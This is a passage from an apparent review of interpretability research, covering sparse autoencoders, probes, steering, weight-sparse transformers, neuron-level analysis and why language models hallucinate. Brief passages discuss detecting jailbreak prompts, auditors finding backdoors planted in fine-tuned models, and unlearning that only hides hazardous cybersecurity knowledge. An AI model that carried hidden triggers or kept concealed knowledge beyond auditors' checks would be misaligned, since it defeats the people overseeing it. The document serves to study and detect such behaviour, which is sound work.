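The SAEs read the residual stream and were each trained on 100 million tokens. Each had 64 times as many features as the stream has dimensions, with 32 active at a time. The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, describe them. They then scored the descriptions by fuzzing, which takes less compute than simulating every activation. In fuzzing, a language model is given passages with some tokens marked and uses the description to judge whether the feature fired on those tokens.

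In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Several measures of reconstruction quality were also similar for the two versions. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, which agrees with Anthropic's earlier finding that such scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

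A random network can produce readable features because it still processes the same word in much the same way each time. An SAE can then find a direction for the word "magenta", and the description "fires on magenta" will score well even though the network has learned nothing about colours. To test this explanation, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation spread across different tokens. A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features are more abstract. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not show this rise.

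SAEs do find something in trained models that is missing from random ones, but the usual description score doesn't measure it. This weakens any claim that features explain more than neurons based on that score alone.

### The comparison with linear probes

Another way to judge SAEs is by whether they help with a practical task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on an attempt to detect harmful intent in user prompts. They wanted a detector that would also work on prompts unlike its training examples. According to *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on their post, they tested it on new jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training.

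The team compared ordinary linear probes, which use every entry of the activation, with probes that use only a few SAE features. It expected the SAE probes to do better on new jailbreaks, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on coincidences in the training data, such as a phrase that appears in many of the harmful examples. The SAE probes did worse, and the ordinary probes were nearly perfect. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

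Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They found that SAE probes did not consistently beat simple methods in any of several harder conditions, including scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers say they were misled several times by promising results that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline. The two studies that reached similar conclusions are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

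Marks objected that such experiments do not test what they seem to, because even if an SAE split activations perfectly into human concepts, a probe on a few of its features might not generalise much better than an ordinary probe. Another commenter added that the SAE starts at a disadvantage because its reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. A probe trained on labelled examples of a concept can use all the information in the activation. The DeepMind team member replied that the size of the gap still counted against SAEs. If an SAE has no good feature for harmful intent, then either the model has no such concept or the SAE failed to find it.

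Marks thought a fairer test would use human understanding of the features. His example was a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies and has come to rely on gender. An engineer can read the labels of the features the classifier uses and remove those about gender, without labelled examples that separate gender from profession. He conceded that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well on this task.

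The probe results therefore support training a linear probe when an engineer already knows what to look for and has labelled examples of it. They provide less evidence about the case researchers designed SAEs for, where nobody knows in advance what the model represents.

### Can features control what a model writes?

Steering tests a feature's effects. The largest comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which used the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 and SAEs from the first Gemma Scope release. For each of two layers per model, *AxBench* took 500 concepts from the labels of the SAE features, so every concept had a feature that supposedly represented it. This should have favoured the SAEs.

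In the detection task, each method had to tell passages that contain a concept from passages that do not. In the steering task, it had to make the model bring the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

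Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single 0 makes the score 0. So an answer that mentions the concept in every line but ignores the instruction scores 0.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
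| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that reduces computation by training only a small number of extra weights. Difference in means takes the average activation over passages with the concept, subtracts the average over passages without it, and uses the result as a direction. It needs labelled examples but almost no computation, and it beat the SAEs on both tasks.

Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic labels, which tend to describe single words and miss broader ideas. Their detection results support this, since AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when they ignored the labels and picked the feature that best separated 144 training examples. But this did not improve steering, so bad labels cannot be the whole explanation unless the features that best detect a concept are often not the ones that produce it.

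In May 2026 Jørgensen and Hansen replied that better labels could make steering work. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they computed the share of each post's tokens on which it fires and looked for a tag that this share predicts well. They dropped tags with too few posts and features with little estimated effect on the output, then kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag. For each pair, they tried 20 steering strengths and chose one by cross-validation.

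On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, features from several forums steered the model about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. The researchers could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well using the same procedure with the available SAEs.

Some of the published steered answers are odd. With the "alcohol" feature turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French, then added a warning about excessive drinking. That answer scored 1.5. With an ornithology feature turned up, it wrote a biography of Walt Disney in which he starts out as a small bird. That answer scored 0 because the rating model gave it no points for the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to a model and doubt its value in products.

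Their comparison was also easier for SAEs than AxBench was. AxBench tested how well each method could produce concepts from a fixed list, whereas the reply first selected the 50 most promising pairs. The tags also seem easier to produce, since prompting scored higher with them too than it did in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun LoRA on their tags, however, so its score comes from the original concepts. They also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept.

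Together, the two studies suggest that some SAE features cause what their labels describe, and that careful selection can find them. An engineer who wants a particular behaviour still has better options than SAE features. The reply matters more for explaining a model than its scores suggest, because a label that passes a steering test is less likely to reflect a coincidence in the passages used to write it.

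### Where sparse autoencoders remain in use

SAEs are most useful when an engineer doesn't have a hypothesis. The DeepMind team member who listed their faults still thought most of their good applications were in discovery. An engineer can look up which features are active when a model gives a strange answer, treat their labels as guesses, and test the guesses by other means.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a free set of SAEs for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The SAEs cover the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer. The release also includes transcoders, which imitate what MLP layers compute and which researchers use to trace a model's steps. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the team as saying that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a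 trillion parameters. An online demonstration by Neuronpedia lets visitors explore safety-relevant features in the largest chat model.

### Training a model with readable units

All the problems so far come from adding a second network to a model that nobody designed to be interpretable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead changed how the model itself is trained. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many units.

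The models are small transformers trained on Python code. To test how readable they are, the researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performs well when every other unit is fixed at its average activation. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary, dense models that predict text equally well. Removing only these circuits severely harmed performance, so they were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

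The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and uses 9 of the 41 connections that its main components have to the rest of the network. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a unit reads from or writes to the residual stream. One neuron in the first MLP layer is positive on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where it determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

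A different circuit determines whether a list of numbers in Python needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the tokens so far. Gao and colleagues realised that this average shrinks as the text gets longer. Two brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, for example, but two in 40 tokens average only 0.05. They predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as a flat one, and it did. An unmatched bracket in a comment caused the opposite mistake. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. Correctly predicting failures on new kinds of input is much better evidence for an explanation than a high description score on familiar text.

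Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. Making a model sparser at a fixed size also makes it worse at predicting text. On harder tasks, some units in sparse models still take part in several concepts, and the bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, too many to follow easily without knowing the task in advance.

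To apply the method to existing models, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used a dense model with only four layers. They also steered the model by changing its activations, so they do not show that it normally works the same way as the sparse model.

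A July 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually. This was not true of Pythia-70M, the dense comparison model.

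## Can single neurons be read after all?

Sparse autoencoders and weight-sparse training both respond to the belief that nobody can read an ordinary model's neurons directly. Cammarata did much to spread that belief by co-writing *Zoom In* and starting the OpenAI project that explained only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons well. On 15 October 2026, he disputed it in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He now argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons have one main job, so researchers can study a network's own parts without first training a second network to untangle them.

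### The cat-and-car neuron again

Olah and colleagues had seen no common shape in the cat faces, car fronts and cat legs that activate InceptionV1's neuron 4e:55. Cammarata now says the common shape is a V, formed by both the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he noticed this in about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the model.

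If the neuron detects a V, it should also fire for V-shaped things other than cats and cars. IBTimes UK reports that it fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, and Head Topics adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Round shapes inhibit it, and according to Hindustan Times it does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The response to pool tables would be a strange coincidence if training had combined cats and cars in one neuron only because they rarely appear together.

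This neuron may respond to the kind of object as well as its shape. Cat legs fit the V description less obviously than cat faces do. On 30 October Cammarata also revised the essay to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is the feature they share.

Cammarata also rejects the example that introduced superposition, in which a car signal spreads over several dog neurons. If the network were storing "car" this way, a later layer would have to recover the car signal from the combination, and he now says that nothing does. He never saw a second circuit of this kind and knows of no published one.

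Cammarata's retrained networks are better evidence about what causes mixed neurons. In the original InceptionV1, researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. He retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons forces a network to mix unrelated things, the smallest versions should be the hardest to read. He reports that their neurons are still readable but cover broader concepts. For example, a small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one has several for particular kinds. He rated the neurons himself, so other people would need to rate them too.

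None of this removes superposition from language models. Qwen3-32B has 1,638,400 neurons, and all of them write to a residual stream with 5,120 dimensions. With 320 neurons per dimension, their output vectors have to overlap even if each neuron has one clear meaning.

### How a neuron collects related triggers

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that responds to one thing starts responding to something related, and then to something related to that. The neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Each step is small, but the first and last triggers look unrelated. Superposition would instead group things because they rarely occur together.

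Other neurons seem to respond to unrelated things only because of the tools used to study them. thezvi quotes Cammarata's description of a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. The decoded addresses contained words with "pr". Another neuron responds to the Titanic but also seemed to have unrelated functions. It often detected that the word "boat" came next, which Cammarata's tool missed because it analyzed only the preceding text.

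With this approach, a determined reader can connect almost any two things. A chain of small steps could lead from "iy" to nearly anything, and a theory that allows every chain would explain nothing. Cammarata can partly avoid this problem by checking the order in which a neuron acquires its triggers during training, which he says is now easier to observe. If "do it yourself" had come before "diy", his account of that neuron would be wrong. He can also test whether his account predicts the neuron's response to new text, a check that does not depend on anyone's sense of what belongs together.

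### Why 1.7% and 90% cannot be compared

In the essay, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often alongside small related ones. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand about 2–4%. He reports similar results for larger models, including Kimi K3, a Chinese model with trillions of parameters.

News reports set the 90% beside the 1.7% from 2023, but the two studies differ in almost every respect. Cammarata has also re-examined GPT-2 XL, the model from 2023, and Hindustan Times reports that result:

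| | OpenAI, 2023 | Cammarata, 2026 | Cammarata, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Neuron pole |
| Criterion | GPT-4's guesses capture half the variance | One main meaning | One main job, often with related offshoots |
| Share that passes | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

The share of units with a single job depends on whether we count poles or whole neurons. If 90% of poles have one job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons have a single job at each pole, and even those can have two jobs in total.

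The criterion matters more. Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly on 100 of 10,000 tokens. A simulator, given a description of the neuron's main job, predicts that it will fire on 100 tokens and gets 60 right. The correlation between predicted and real activations is then about 0.6, below the roughly 0.7 that a neuron needed to pass in 2023. A reader who sees that the 60 tokens share a theme, and that the other 40 tokens that activate the neuron are offshoots of it, could still count the neuron as having one main job.

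The comparison within GPT-2 XL is closer because the model stays the same. In a sample of 500 neurons, 1.7% would be eight or nine neurons, while 70% is 350. The sampling error is small:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.04

If the sample is random, the share in the whole model is probably between 66% and 74%. Chance cannot explain a difference of this size. But the margin assumes that the label "one main meaning" is right for each of the 500 neurons, and a stricter reader could move the result by much more than four points. The tools also improved, and the two percentages don't show how much of the difference comes from better tools and how much from the looser criterion. One way to find out would be to give the new descriptions to a simulator and score them as OpenAI did in 2023.

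Cammarata says the percentages depend on where he sets thresholds. A neuron for Donald Trump also fires weakly on MAGA hats and on people connected with him, and the Titanic neuron fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, so counting weak activations adds related meanings. When he looked only at strong activations in the sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but he describes these samples as relatively small. He doubts that a single score matters much and included one because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

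### Nanda's objections and the technical paper

Some OpenAI employees called the essay a historic moment, while one observer quoted by thezvi had the impression that many interpretability researchers thought it was merely good work. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* was hopeful but warned that Cammarata might be wrong about the neurons, or only about what follows from them.

Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and he thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. He also objects that nobody can guarantee a complete account of a neuron.

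Cammarata argues that the definition's dividing line matters less than why several things share a neuron. If they share it because the network treats them as similar, an engineer can learn something from the grouping, which would not be true of an arbitrary one. This is a reasonable reply for someone who wants to understand the network, but it does not help someone who needs to know whether a neuron labelled "Titanic" will stay inactive on everything else.

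The technical companion that Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, appeared on 10 November, with Cammarata as a co-author. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) study Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rather than repeating the audit of Qwen3-32B. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs and uses only a few of them for each token.

To find out how many activations matter, they first set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these MLPs to a neutral value at every step, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right next token, averaged over a text. A loss of 2.0, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the right token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. A neuron's influence comes mostly from its extreme values, above the 97th percentile of its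 activations or below the 3rd.

Tigges and colleagues also changed the question that Nanda had objected to, because whether two triggers belong to "one concept" depends on the reader. They instead group a neuron's activations by what the neuron does in the network. For each activation, they trace which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons it affected. They then cluster these small circuits into what they call modes. One neuron, for instance, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare tornado mode.

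Most of the neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. The researchers say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, so their claim is more modest than the essay's title suggests. Clustering also needs a rule for when two circuits count as the same, so the definition still involves a choice. But other researchers can inspect and vary a rule more easily than a reader's intuition.

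NeuronScope splits a neuron's activity into separate meanings and then describes each one, which suits neurons that have several modes. It starts from the text that activates the neuron, whereas Tigges and colleagues start from the circuits around it, so a neuron could have two meanings under one method and a single mode under the other.

In the last part of the study, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways:

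  1. Detection: a judge model reads the description and decides whether the neuron fires in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

  2. Simulation: the judge guesses the neuron's activation at each token, and the researchers use the guesses in place of the real values. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that could be undone.

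  3. Synthesis: an agent uses the description to write new text. Some of this text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is the easiest to pass. For a neuron that fires on Colorado, the description "American places" is too broad, but it would still distinguish most Colorado passages from random text. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. The simulation result is more informative because it measures what the neuron does to the model's predictions, like the ablation score that OpenAI found too expensive to use widely in 2023. Writing text that activates a neuron beyond its previous maximum shows that the description identifies a real trigger, though the neuron may have others.

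These results partly answer Nanda's first objection but not his worry about completeness. A 2.9% rise in average loss is weak evidence about rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous on one token in a million, researchers could remove or misdescribe the activations responsible with almost no effect on the average.

### Small circuits made of neurons

Months before the essay, Arora and colleagues had tested a related belief, that a circuit made of neurons must be much larger than one made of SAE features. They used Llama 3.1 8B and the subject-verb task, in which the model must continue "The parents" with "are". To find the circuit, they needed to know how much each neuron contributes to the difference in score between the right verb and the wrong one.

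Patching every neuron separately would take hundreds of thousands of runs. A gradient estimates all the effects together. It gives the amount by which the lead would change for a small change in each activation:

attribution = (activation on "The parents" − activation on "The parent") × (change in the lead per unit of activation)

If a neuron's activation is 5 on the plural prompt and 1 on the singular one, and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to the lead of "are", its attribution is 0.8. The researchers keep the neurons with the highest attributions, fix the rest at their average activations and measure how well the resulting circuit performs.

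The second factor is the weak point because a model is full of soft switches, so a small change may have a very different effect from a large one. The usual remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts (ten in this study). Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which freezes the switches, the attention weights and the rescaling of the residual stream at their values on the current prompt. This produces a linear approximation of the model on that prompt, which requires only one backward pass. The researchers use the approximation only to choose neurons, and they test the resulting circuits in the original model.

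Gated neurons need one more rule because they multiply two quantities. In the earlier example, g·x = 3 and u·x = 2 gave an activation of about 5.7. With the switch frozen, the gradient assigns 5.7 to the gate and 5.7 to the input, so the total is twice the activation. RelP halves both amounts so that they add up to 5.7.

With this method, about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the circuits were as sparse as those made of SAE features. The results also held when the researchers did not pair each prompt with an altered version, and further tests on Gemma 2 models supported them.

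Part of the improvement came from measuring the neurons directly. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of an MLP's output vector, each of which is a sum over all the layer's neurons. These entries have no activation function of their own, so training puts little pressure on features to line up with them, and the comparisons gave little evidence about the neurons themselves. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

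These results show that researchers can find the neurons that matter for a simple task without an SAE, but not that each of the 200 neurons has one meaning. The neurons may therefore still be hard to describe, even though a small circuit is easier to study than a large one.

### Pushing neurons one at a time

The *Neuron Persona Library* uses a cruder test of what neurons cause. It pushed each of a model's 442,368 neurons on its own, first up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 replies were off topic. Visitors to the site can look up any neuron by its layer and number and read the model's replies.

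Since each neuron produced two replies, between 17,110 and 34,220 neurons (4–8% of the total) made the model claim another identity in at least one direction. So a single neuron can visibly change an answer, even when hundreds of thousands of others are still working normally.

Calling these "persona neurons" would be a mistake, because a strong push can take a neuron outside its normal range, where it may disrupt the model in ways that never occur in ordinary use. A neuron that makes the model claim to be a sailor when pushed might normally respond to knots, ropes or something unrelated to sailing. To show that it matters which neuron is pushed, researchers would also have to push the residual stream equally hard in random directions and count how often the model claims to be someone else. Every reply in the library answers the same question, so the library doesn't show how these neurons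 affect other tasks, such as translation or calculation.

### Reading what a neuron writes

Most work on neurons has described what activates them. Jasmine Shone, who took part in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic instead studied what neurons add to the residual stream. Every neuron has a fixed output vector, so in principle an engineer has to interpret it only once for each pole. But the vector is hard to interpret because it is a list of thousands of numbers.

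The logit lens, a technique from 2020, translates such a vector into words by skipping the rest of the model. At the end of a normal run, the model scores each token by taking the dot product of the residual stream with a fixed vector for that token. The logit lens does the same with a vector from an earlier layer. If h is the vector to be read and w is the fixed vector for "John", then

logit-lens score for "John" = w·h

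The highest-scoring tokens form the reading. This works well near the end of the model but less well in earlier layers, because the layers that follow may transform the vector before it affects the output.

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which the company introduced in 2026 while studying the concepts that models can report on, takes the later layers into account. As thezvi explains in *No Space Like J-Space*, it measures the average causal effect of changes in the residual stream on the model's eventual output. In slightly simplified form, the calculation has these steps:

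  1. Run the model on many ordinary texts. Popular Rationalism's *The Test That Knows It Is a Test* gives the number as 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens.

  2. At a chosen layer, compute how much a small change in each entry of the residual stream would raise or lower the later score of each token.

  3. Average these effects over all the texts. The result is one new vector, v, for each token at that layer.

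  4. Score the vector h with v instead of w:

J-lens score for "John" = v·h

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers and w for "John" is (1, 0). A neuron adds (0, 2), so its logit-lens score for "John" is zero. If later layers, on average, add half of the second number to the first, then v is (1, 0.5) and the J-lens score is 1, because it includes the neuron's effect on "John" through those layers.

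This calculation limits the J-lens in three ways. It averages over prompts, so a vector may have a different effect on a particular prompt. It is based on small changes, but a neuron may make a large one. It also describes effects only in single tokens, and a neuron might do something that no token describes, such as helping a later attention block find the start of a sentence.

### The "John" neuron

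*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It is active when the model names the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the same contribution to the residual stream, which promotes the token "John". Someone who looked only at the prompts would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

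An existing automated description of what activates this neuron does not mention John. The neuron also shows why researchers need to treat positive and negative activations separately. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it writes "John" by adding the reverse of its output vector. An engineer who looked up only the vector itself would be interpreting the opposite direction.

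Whether this counts as one meaning depends on what the engineer wants to know. The neuron's single effect is to promote the word "John", but it does not represent one particular person. An engineer can therefore easily predict what the neuron does once it fires, but less easily predict when it will fire.

Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If neurons routinely stored arbitrary mixtures, we would expect many to write "John" together with something unrelated, which other neurons would then have to cancel. The estimate counts sampled cases rather than whole neurons, and it concerns what neurons write. It therefore does not conflict with the older finding that many neurons fire on unrelated text, and it cannot confirm Cammarata's 90%.

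They also moved the outputs of neurons to other layers and found that these outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Researchers had reason to doubt this, because representations seem to change from layer to layer. If the finding holds, an engineer can compare the outputs of neurons in layers 10 and 20 without translating between the layers.

### From readable neurons to useful ones

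If the readings are right, engineers should be able to choose useful neurons based on them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tests this on open models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons using their top-activating passages, automated descriptions and J-lens readings, without labelled examples or further training.

The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors worked about as well for steering as directions found by training. In steering tests by Wu and colleagues, SAE features did much worse than trained methods, but those tests used different models and concepts, so the two results do not show that neurons are better than SAE features. The results for selected neurons also provide little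 evidence about the typical neuron, because the method picks the most promising ones for each purpose.

Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. They used models that researchers had given hidden behaviours, such as a backdoor, which makes a model behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. The comparison helped an auditor find these behaviours. An SAE trained on the original model might lack features for what fine-tuning changed, whereas the neurons are still the same units with slightly different weights.

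Individual facts are harder to locate. Shone and Dunlap had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, and Huang and colleagues had similarly failed to change a year by patching one neuron. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. The model reaches the answer through several readable paths, so it can still get there when researchers block one.

This makes facts difficult to delete. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. These models scored worse on questions about the subject, as intended, but most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

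Other researchers can now check many of these claims without running a large model. In a 9 November 2026 post on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, Neuronpedia announced a collection of 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

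## Why does training produce models that hallucinate?

In May 2025, OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai and his colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain such answers by examining the two stages of training, without looking inside the model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which produces a base model. In post-training, the company turns the base model into an assistant, partly by trying to reduce hallucinations. The researchers argue that pretraining creates pressure to invent facts, and that the usual tests then reward models for continuing to guess.

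### From writing statements to judging them

Models copy some falsehoods from their training text. To show that this is not the only cause of hallucinations, Kalai and colleagues assume that the text contains no errors. A model could then avoid errors by always answering "I don't know" or by only repeating its training text, but either would make it bad at predicting new text. A perfect predictor would also make no errors, but it would need an impossible amount of data.

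The proof compares writing statements with an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Let V be the set of valid statements, which includes honest admissions of ignorance, and E the set of plausible false ones. A test draws half of its items from real text and half at random from E. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements, the model's verdict counts as "valid". Then

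error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of real text above it.

For example, suppose the training text mentions 1,000 people equally often, and each mention gives the person's birthday. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays. For each of the other 200 people, it assigns equal probability to all 365 dates.

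  1. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones, so the threshold is 1/364,000.

  2. Each learned birthday has a probability of 1/1,000, far above the threshold. Each date for an unknown person has 1/365,000, just below it.

  3. The model therefore rejects every statement about the 200 unknown people, including the 200 true ones. These make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 10%.

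  4. Four fifths of the model's output lies above the threshold, and so does four fifths of real text. This makes δ zero.

The theorem gives an error rate of at least 0.2 − 0.003, or 19.7%. The true rate is 19.9%, because the model guesses the birthdays of about a fifth of the people and one guess in 365 is right.

The general proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. This is more than twice the statement's weight in the test, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate when it generates text as to its error rate on the test. If the model rejects true statements, it gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|, for a total of at most |V|/|E|. A calibrated model must put as much probability below the threshold as real text does, and the part that doesn't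 go to true statements goes to false ones.

### Does the bound apply to a model that can abstain?

Kalai and colleagues compare a calibrated model to a weather forecaster whose predicted chances of rain match how often it rains. Pretraining should make δ, the calibration error, small because it minimizes the loss on real text. If a model put too much probability on responses above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down would lower the loss, and a flexible model would already have learned to do so. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning.

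An assistant doesn't have to stay calibrated in this sense. Suppose the model in the example answers "I don't know" about all 200 unknown people. All of its output lies above the threshold, compared with 80% of real text, so δ is 0.2 and the lower bound falls to about zero. The model makes no errors, but it no longer imitates real text. It could still predict very accurately which questions it can answer, which is a different kind of calibration.

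The theorem therefore doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues make this point with the example of a system that answers using a fixed database and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". Other theorists they cite found a related trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data either produces some invalid statements or fails to produce the full range of valid ones.

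Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text wouldn't stop a base model from hallucinating. When asked for a person's birthday, a calibrated model outputs "I don't know" as often as that answer appears in the text. But people write "I don't know" when they don't know the date themselves, and a person who gives the date in an obituary does know it. The model therefore learns how often writers lack a fact, which is little help in recognizing which facts it lacks itself.

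### Facts that appear only once

How much a base model must invent depends on how many facts are missing from its training text, which nobody can count directly. Kalai and colleagues estimate this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If all the mentions of people's birthdays in the text were shuffled, the last one would be new only if that person's birthday appeared nowhere else. The chance of this equals the share of mentions whose fact appears exactly once, which the researchers call the singleton rate. This rate also approximates the chance that the next mention, outside the training text, will concern a birthday the model has never seen.

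The singleton rate for birthdays is the share of birthday mentions in the training data that are the only mention of that person's birthday. If Einstein's birthday appears eight times and two other people's appear once each, the rate is two in ten, even though two of the three people are singletons. When the rate is 20%, a calibrated base model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. These need not be the birthdays that appeared once, since a model can memorize those. The bound concerns unseen birthdays, whose number the singletons help to estimate.

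The exact theorem applies to what the researchers call arbitrary facts, where each answer is random and unrelated to the others. It also assumes a single way of writing each fact and training questions drawn from the same distribution as later ones. With s for the singleton rate, N for the number of training examples and |E| for the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, it holds with a probability of at least 99% that

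error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, |E| is 364, so the second term is about 0.005. The third term matters more in small samples. With s = 0.2 and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million examples but about 8% for one million. A much stronger bound is impossible, because a calibrated algorithm that memorizes every fact it has seen and guesses the rest has an error rate close to s.

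Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier form of this result, which did not include questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) points out that this framework does not define truth separately from the training text, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it stated a truth that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 version lets the researcher decide which statements are errors, but it still assumes that everything in the training text is valid.

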